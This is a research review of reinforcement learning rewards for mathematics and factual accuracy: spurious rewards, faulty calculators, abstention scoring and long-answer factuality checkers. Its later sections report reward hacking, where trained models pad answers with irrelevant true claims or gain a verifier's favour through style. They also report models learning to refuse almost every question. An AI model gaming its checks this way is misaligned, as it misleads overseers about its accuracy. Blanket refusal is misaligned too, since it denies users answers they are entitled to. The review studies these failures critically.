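A model trained with a verifier may improve for reasons other than the verifier's judgments. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Rewarding right answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, from 49.4 to 78.5 percent. Rewarding each answer at random, with a probability of one half, raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding selected wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

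The random rewards mostly failed on other model families, with Llama and OLMo2 models improving little or getting worse. OLMo2 made significant gains only from correct rewards. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent, while a token at 90 percent never reaches its upper limit, which would be 108 percent. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned in Python code, without running it, in 65 percent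 of its answers before training and in over 90 percent afterwards. Before training, 60.9 percent of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of its other answers.

Using code more often can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in 90 percent of answers would have raised overall accuracy to 57.6 percent, a gain of about 8 points. Even using it in every answer would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points. The rest of the gain must come from higher accuracy on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

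Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models were given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation: random rewards harm stronger models less because these models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. It also argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains.

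Contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues found such gains on new problems. Random rewards raised the score of an OLMo-2 checkpoint from early in mid-training by an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, though four of the runs produced most of that gain. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints.

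They also tested the third explanation by training two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on one set of answers and 13.7 on another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference.

Another test replaced the math questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a math problem was kept, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 percent. Such training may mainly help a model use abilities it already has, or give its answers more reliably.

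The contribution of the verifier's judgments therefore depends on the model and the test. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, random rewards gave 4.3 points and correct rewards gave 79.5, so nearly all of that gain depended on rewarding the right answers. The OLMo-2 result is better evidence that feedback from calculation can fix arithmetic, because the problems were new and both runs started from the same model.

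Few studies include a random-reward control, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. ARCHER's comparisons also lack this control. Guo and colleagues' gains on Llama 3.1 are harder to attribute to this effect, since random rewards generally failed to improve Llama models.

### When the calculator is wrong

Training a model to rely on a calculator also exposes it to the calculator's mistakes. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 short calculations, each with a calculator's result in the prompt. In some tests the result had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign, with no error message. Accuracy fell as much as 47 percent below what the models achieved without a calculator. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it.

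Adding a sentence that warned the models the tool could be wrong and asked them to verify its output often helped. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised accuracy from 46 to 81 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 60 to 84 percent for Cohere's Command-R+. GPT-4 improved only from 86 to 89 percent and Gemini 1.5 from 93 to 95, because they had caught most of the errors without a warning. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the warning only helps models that can do the calculation themselves, and those models need a calculator less.

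Rewards for tool use could make the problem worse. ARCHER's tool score compares each recorded result with the output of the same calculator, so a wrong result from a faulty calculator would still earn full credit. Only the answer score would penalize the error, provided the answer key came from another source. If the faulty calculator also graded the answers, training would reinforce its mistakes. For example, if it returned 1,766 for 37 × 48 and one of the eight answers was 1,766, that answer would get an advantage of +2.65, while the three correct ones would get −0.38 each.

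## Hallucination in short answers: credit for admitting ignorance

A model that gets 37 × 48 wrong can learn to write out the steps or call a calculator, but it can't use reasoning to work out a stranger's birthday it never learned. Without a search engine, its best answer is "I don't know". Whether finetuning makes that answer common depends on how the grader scores it.

### Facts seen once or never

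In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors to pretraining by showing that generating true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones.

A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by accepting the statements above some cutoff and rejecting the rest. A model that rarely generated false statements would have to give them low probabilities, and the classifier would then work well. If no classifier can work well, the model must generate many false statements. In symbols:

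error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid and |E| is the number that are errors. The misclassification rate comes from a test with a cutoff of 1/|E|, in which half the statements are training text and half are random errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training text that does.

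If a birthday never appears in training, a classifier can only guess whether a proposed date is correct, so its misclassification rate is one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the language model must give the wrong date almost every time unless δ is large.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, and errors in real text would only add to the model's own. The bound is also informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models that imitate their training text well, but finetuned models need not be limited by it.

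Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate the share not yet seen. The exact bound subtracts δ and two correction terms. The corrections lower the 20 percent to 18 with 100 million training examples and to 8 with one million.

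### Finetuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers could try to fill these gaps by finetuning on the missing facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled many answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none were correct. They finetuned copies of the model on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts.

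The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm if training stopped early. After 50 passes through the data, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 25.8 percent of test questions correctly, compared with 40.0 percent for one trained only on the best-known facts. On test facts that the original model had reliably got right, the two models scored 55.8 and 98.4 percent respectively.

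Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually have. It then gives that kind of answer when a new question is unfamiliar. In one experiment, the answer to every unfamiliar multiple-choice question in the training set was B or C. Llama 2 7B's answers to unfamiliar test questions then drifted toward an even split between B and C.

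The same mechanism can teach a model to abstain. When the researchers labeled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave that label to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model abstained equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

### What a guess is worth

Reinforcement learning needs no such labels, but it does need a score for abstaining. Suppose a grader gives R points for a right answer, W for a wrong one and A for "I don't know". An answer that is right with probability p is worth pR + (1 − p)W on average, which is more than A when

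p > (A − W) / (R − W)

If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, this threshold is zero, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a flawed answer.

They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. If a model is 60 percent confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. The table compares this with other rewards, most of them from the experiments below.

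| Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above a confidence of | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% | −0.6 |

In the fourth row, answering is worth 0.8 points but abstaining is worth 1, so the model should abstain.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 2 points on plain accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini trails by 47. If each loses three points, both score worse than a model that never answers.

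Kang and colleagues tested how the score affects training. They gave Llama 2 7B a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often when abstaining also earned −3, and abstained more often when abstaining earned 0.

### The hallucination tax

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only right answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured how this affects a model's willingness to decline a question. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction in every prompt to answer "I don't know" if the model didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30 percent of unanswerable math word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training. Song and colleagues call this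 loss the hallucination tax.

They then had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number, and replaced 10 percent of the training set with these. "I don't know" earned 1 point on an unanswerable problem and 0 on an answerable one.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
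| Unanswerable competition problems declined | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K, correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023, correct | 57% | 50% |

The 99 percent score doesn't establish that abstention learned on mathematics carries over to facts, because the test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100 percent. The mathematics scores rule out blanket refusal only for mathematics.

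This reward also doesn't teach a model to admit doubt about a question that has an answer, because "I don't know" then gets the same zero as a mistake. Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only if the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's solution is to be right. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and judged 87 percent successful, so some of the training may also have rewarded giving up on solvable problems.

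### A penalty for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained with a reward that gives −1 for abstaining, the same as for a wrong answer.

The difference matters most on questions the model can't answer. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers, six wrong and two "I don't know". With two reward levels, all eight earn −1 and the group provides no learning signal. With three levels, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If four answers are right, two are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention gets −0.30, so training discourages abstaining on questions the model usually gets right.

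Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from one dataset, CRAG, and tested it on four. These are the averages without retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Imitating the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows come close to the fair test of the report's main argument, since only the score for abstaining changed. The three-level reward produced about two-thirds fewer wrong answers than the two-level one, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower. The imitation result also fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding, because many of the correct answers were probably new to the model.

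Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold, and the trained models followed. These results are for CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main score, the share right minus the share wrong, also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention counts for half a point, the model in the last row scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people using the model.

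The method also needs a verifier that recognizes right answers. These experiments used a language model as the judge. When a simple rule-based check replaced it, the trained model abstained on about 96 percent of questions and got almost none right. Such a check can reject right answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes answering look riskier than it is. If it rejected 40 percent of right answers, a model that was 80 percent sure would earn the +1 only 48 percent of the time, and it would get a higher average reward by abstaining.

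### When models refuse almost everything

Rewarding abstention can have the same result even with a better judge. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It also gives up to 1 point for the share of claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, and adds or subtracts 1 for format.

On 300 SimpleQA questions, this training lowered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's wrong answers from 78.0 to 57.7 percent and raised its refusals from 20.3 to 40.7 percent. Right answers stayed at 1.7 percent, or five questions, so wrong answers fell because the model refused more often.

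Checking the reasoning against the knowledge base contributed little to this improvement. Without that part of the reward, the model still answered only 60.7 percent of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and on a Chinese version of the test it got 41.0 percent wrong, compared with 58.3 percent when the check was included. When the researchers changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, the model refused more often at first, but then went back to guessing and ended up getting 78.7 percent wrong on SimpleQA.

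Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* In four of their five runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 percent of training questions. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or left out the supervised stage before reinforcement learning, and some did both.

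Amatya and colleagues point out that if a model answers correctly with probability p, answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below two-thirds. A small model's p is far below that on hard questions, so refusing nearly everything comes close to maximizing its expected reward. Once every sampled answer is a refusal, GRPO also has no successful attempt to reinforce.

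The fifth run used the supervised stage and the paper's learning rate, and refused only 0.2 percent of the time. That wasn't a success either, because its average reward was about −0.64, while a refusal would have earned at least 0 even with the format penalty. Depending on the training setup, the same reward led the model to refuse almost always or almost never.

A much smaller reward for refusing can also greatly change a model's behavior. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 0.1 points for a refusal, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6 to 13.0 percent, while its right answers fell from 2.7 to 1.8 percent. It got about 12 percent of the questions it still attempted right, close to the 10 percent at which answering and refusing earn the same average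 reward. On TriviaQA, whose training questions were part of the training data, right answers rose from 33.7 to 45.4 percent.

With another model, Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 training steps, while accuracy rose mainly afterwards. Models therefore seem to learn caution faster than accuracy. The caution also extended beyond short questions, and Qwen3-4B began to decline about 30 percent of requests for biographies.

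### Thresholds stated in the prompt

These rewards build a single confidence threshold for answering into the model, but a medical service may need a higher one than a quiz app. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, so that one model can serve both.

So far, small open models mostly fail to follow such instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75 percent, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

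The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent all four scored lower than they would have by never answering.

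Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model by asking it whether its answer is correct and withholding the answer if the probability of "yes" is too low. They need to adjust these probabilities using questions with known answers. This method beat the "I abstain" line at a 50 percent threshold when Moon adjusted the probabilities on the same questions used for testing. It did worse than that line at a 75 percent threshold when he adjusted them on TriviaQA and tested on another dataset, PopQA.

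*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports a similar limit. On TriviaQA, a separate model trained to select answers gave more answers than a calibrated confidence filter, with a lower error rate, but the study doesn't claim that this shows reliable abstention across datasets. Training may still help, since *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that its method gives fine control over the confidence threshold without calibration after training and with little loss of general ability.

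### The cost of refusing

Users may dislike a model that often says it doesn't know. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals lowered overall ratings more than any other fault, so a preference score can undo the penalty for guessing. Suppose a preference score is added to TruthRL's reward, and it gives any answer one point more than a refusal. A right answer is then worth 2, and a wrong answer or a refusal is worth 0, so guessing again earns more on average than refusing whenever the model has any chance of being right.

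Some of this dislike is reasonable, because a model may refuse a question it would have answered correctly. Scoring responses only as right, wrong or refusals also leaves out useful partial answers. For example, if a user asks for Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" is true and more informative than "I don't know".

Refusals can also make a model look more accurate than it is. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues found that the released KnowRL model was right on 5.7 percent of the questions it attempted, up from 2.0 percent for the model it started from. But the original model attempted 449 questions and got nine right, while the trained one attempted only 35 and got two right.

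## Hallucination in long answers: feedback from retrieved evidence

A short answer is right, wrong or a refusal, but a biography with 30 claims usually mixes true and false ones. A single rating of the whole biography can't show which claims to drop, and refusing to write it would lose the true claims along with the false ones. Most feedback on long answers therefore comes from checking each claim separately.

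### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry." An automatic checker scores this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into single claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both prizes were in chemistry.
2. A search engine looks for passages about each claim.
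3. A language model compares each claim with the passages. The first three claims have support, but the last does not, because Curie's first prize was in physics.
4. The checker divides the supported claims by all the claims, which gives a factual precision of 3/4, or 75 percent.

The best-known checkers differ mainly in the first step, as Amatya and colleagues explain. FActScore's way of splitting a text suits only biographies. SAFE extended the approach to other topics by adding two steps. It rewrites vague references, so that "she won two Nobel Prizes" becomes "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", and it discards claims that don't bear on the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. It uses the surrounding sentences as context during extraction, so it needs no rewriting step. It also has no relevance check, because its developers argued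 that SAFE's check threw out many verifiable claims too.

Precision doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so some studies combine it with a rough measure of recall. Recall is F/K, capped at 1, where F is the number of supported claims and K is the number a full answer should contain. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. With K at 20, an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 0.18, while one with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.8.

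All these scores also depend on the search, because a true claim counts the same as a false one if the checker finds no evidence for it.

### Training on the more accurate answer

The first training methods used these scores offline. FactTune, which Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the model write several responses to a prompt and scores them with FActScore. It then uses DPO to train the model on pairs of responses, one more precise than the other.

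FLAME, Lin and colleagues' method, also changes the imitation step before DPO. For prompts that ask for facts, the model imitates its own earlier responses instead of human-written ones, so that it doesn't train on facts it never learned. The DPO step ranks responses to these prompts by factual precision, and responses to other prompts by an ordinary reward for following instructions.

FLAME's published precision on biographies was 5.6 points higher than that of standard training, but the imitation step alone had already produced a lead of 4.8 points. DPO then lowered precision by 1.6 points for FLAME and 2.4 for standard training, so the factual pairs seem to have limited the loss from DPO rather than raised precision.

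These pairs can also teach a model to write less. The more accurate response is often shorter because it leaves out doubtful claims, and DPO doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. Chen and colleagues therefore paired only responses of similar length. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and took the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the difference exceeded 10 percentage points and the chosen response's length was within 10 percent of the rejected one's.

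After an imitation step and training on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's average precision on six tests rose from 45.0 to 67.8 percent, and its answers contained slightly more supported claims. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8 percent of the time, so although matching the lengths had prevented short answers, it had not kept the answers useful.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

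Chen and colleagues then moved to online training, but VeriScore was too slow for this, taking about two minutes per answer. At that speed, checking four answers to each of 4,000 prompts one after another would take 22 days. They cut the time to less than five seconds per answer by sending all of an answer's claims to the search engine and the language model at once. The checking still occupied 32 of the 72 GPUs in the training run.

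Their reward has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first part is close to factual precision. Adding 1 to T prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, and also gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision. Four supported claims out of five score 0.67, while 16 out of 20 score 0.76. The second part rewards detail, since a model can reach perfect precision by stating one safe fact. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 to 20 supported claims adds about three times as much as going from 40 to 50.

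The third part measures relevance. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said he was an immigration attorney, then added many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would score highly on precision and detail. To judge relevance, the original model first writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether the answer being judged is better than the reference.

The table shows averages over the six tests. The last column gives how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

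| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After imitating its own most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Then DPO on precision pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Or online training with the three-part reward | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training with the online reward lowered the hallucination rate by 23.1 points and raised the number of supported claims by 23 percent. The answers were hardly more precise than those from DPO, so the main advantage was that they stayed useful. The model answered the test questions without a search engine.

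This headline model had λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, so it trained without the separate reward for detail. Other weights show why:

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Factual precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

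The second row has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the headline model, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained many true but general statements that had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at precision and detail would have chosen this model.

No people checked these results. The final tests used VeriScore, the same checking method as the reward, although different models split and judged the claims. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing in a way that suits VeriScore.

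### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a separate team (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with no partial credit. Their verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. Because the verifier doesn't split the answer into claims and the researchers collected the web pages before training, the system checks two to four times as many answers in the same time as one using a VeriScore reward.

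The rule is stricter than VeriScore because an answer with even one contradiction gets no reward, but more lenient because it doesn't penalize false claims that the web pages don't mention.

Consider two answers to the same question. One makes two claims, both right, and the other makes 20 claims, of which 16 are right.

| Answer | Plain precision | F / (T + 1) | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
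| 2 of 2 right | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 16 of 20 right | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0, if the evidence exposes an error |

Only the middle reward ranks the longer answer first. The binary reward need not produce very short answers, though, because it penalizes doubtful claims much more than safe ones. Suppose an answer has 16 claims that are each 99 percent likely to be right and four that are each 50 percent likely, and the verifier catches every error. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.99¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 5 percent. Dropping the four doubtful claims raises it to 85 percent. Dropping one safe claim as well raises it only to 86 percent, a gain that even a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model can outweigh.

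That penalty is the only part of the objective that discourages the model from saying only "I don't know", an answer that contradicts nothing and so earns the same reward as a correct one. In one comparison, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers with β at 0.001 but not with β at 0.003. The main run with Qwen3-8B also used 0.001, so the strength required evidently depends on the setup.

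The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are false, and the average rate covers biographies and a second test of long answers. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges answers to general instructions. The last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, average | AlpacaEval | General skills |
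|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on precision pairs | 66.9% | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, judge of overall quality | 80.4% | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, binary reward | 45.8% | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward lowered the average hallucination rate from 61.9 to 37.5 percent and left general skills about the same. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly dropped false claims, as expected from the calculation above. The researchers also used the skills tests to decide when to stop training, ending it if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any test, which helped limit the measured losses.

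The judge of overall quality was a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 10. Training on these scores raised the share of false claims by 3.5 points. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample answer, the judge raised its score by only 0.1. Accuracy therefore affected the reward, but so weakly that other qualities could outweigh it.

### How models game the checks

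With partial credit, a model can raise its score in several ways without improving the answer. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When they had the verifier rate accuracy from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain styles higher. AlpacaEval scores fell in both cases.

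Amatya and colleagues trained a model on F/(T + 1) alone. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67.

The relevance part of Chen and colleagues' reward is too small to prevent this by itself. On biographies, the untrained model averages about 12 supported claims out of 28, which gives a score of 12/29, or 0.41. Even the full relevance bonus of 0.1 raises this only to 0.51, far below the score for the essay on garden designers.

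Padding can also hide errors in an answer that stays on topic. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical model, describes this problem for a penalty equal to the share of an answer's claims that are false. If four of 20 claims are false, the penalty is 0.2. Adding 20 easy, correct statements halves it to 0.1 without correcting anything. A strict penalty also led the model to shorten its answers to avoid risk.

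Baichuan's developers changed the penalty in two ways. They group claims with the same meaning and count each group once, so repeating a fact in other words doesn't improve the score. They also weight each group by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, so an error in a central statement raises the penalty more than an error in a marginal one. Because this weight is based on similarity to the answer and not to the question, the method should discourage repetition better than it discourages new facts that are true but pointless.

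The second change makes the penalty depend on how well the answer does its medical task:

reward = task score + σ( 10 · (task score − 0.85) / 0.2 ) × (−weighted share of false claims)

At a task score of 0.75, less than 1 percent of the penalty applies, and at 0.95, over 99 percent does. This lets the model learn to give useful answers before errors reduce its reward much. If a fifth of the weighted claims are false, though, an answer with a task score of 0.75 gets a reward of 0.749 and one with a task score of 0.95 gets 0.751. The model then gains almost nothing from a better answer unless it also removes the errors.

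*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an answer for good writing only if a judge finds nothing in it unsupported by the source text. Training Qwen3-4B this way lowered its hallucination rate on questions about supplied documents from 3.3 to 1.0 percent and raised its score on a creative writing test from 17.0 to 27.5. The same model supplied the reward and measured the hallucination rate, so an independent judge might find a smaller reduction.

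### An attempt to reproduce five methods

These studies use different models, tests and checkers, and the methods' developers ran most of the comparisons. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, KnowRL, Chen and colleagues' three-part reward, FactAlign and FAITH. They did not test FactTune or the binary reward.

FactAlign labels a response desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's average. It also labels individual sentences, and trains on both kinds of label with KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need preference pairs. FAITH samples several answers to a question to estimate whether the model can answer it correctly, adds this estimate to the prompt, and trains with PPO.

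The researchers first followed each method's original setup as closely as they could, but they could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. KnowRL's high refusal rate is described above, and the table shows the main results for the other four.

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, lead over standard training in biography precision | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
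| FLAME, answers preferred to those from standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| Three-part reward, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| Three-part reward, precision on general questions | 60.2% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 64.7% |
| FAITH, average gain in precision without its search stage | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

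FLAME became more accurate, as its paper reported, but the claim that it did so without becoming less helpful did not hold up. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points. The failed retraining of that model omitted a set of general preference data, and FactAlign's developers had also reported a small loss when they left those data out.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests. TruthfulQA is the set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

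| Method | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | Precision on general questions | TruthfulQA, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Three-part reward | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 17.0% |

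No method clearly beat the untrained model. FAITH's lead on biographies becomes statistically significant when irrelevant claims don't count, but this is an artifact, because the method trains on short quiz answers and its biographies averaged three words.

Only the three-part reward produced a real gain. With irrelevant claims removed, the model trained with it had an F1@20 of 0.342 on biographies, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. This gain is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20.

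The reinforcement learning or preference step changed little in any method, moving precision by less than three points from the imitation step before it. Online and offline training showed no clear difference. Amatya and colleagues suggest that imitation had already fixed the length and format of the answers, leaving little for the later step to change.

They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36 to 46 percent of the biographies from every method except FAITH. The untrained model also produced such claims. Removing them lowered the untrained model's biography precision by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 points for the model trained with the three-part reward. On general questions, the drop was larger for the trained model. The reward gives credit for irrelevant facts, but these results don't show that training on it made them more common.

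The limits of the reproduction most affect its results for the three-part reward. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about 11 percent of the original number, and trained small add-on matrices called adapters instead of all the weights. The average reward barely rose during the run, so the model had hardly begun to learn from it. They had predicted a gain far below the published one, and precision improved by roughly a tenth as much.

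In their test of FLAME on the common benchmark, Llama 3.1 imitated responses from Llama 2 70B, although the method depends on a model imitating its own responses. They also ran each method only once, so chance could account for some of the differences.

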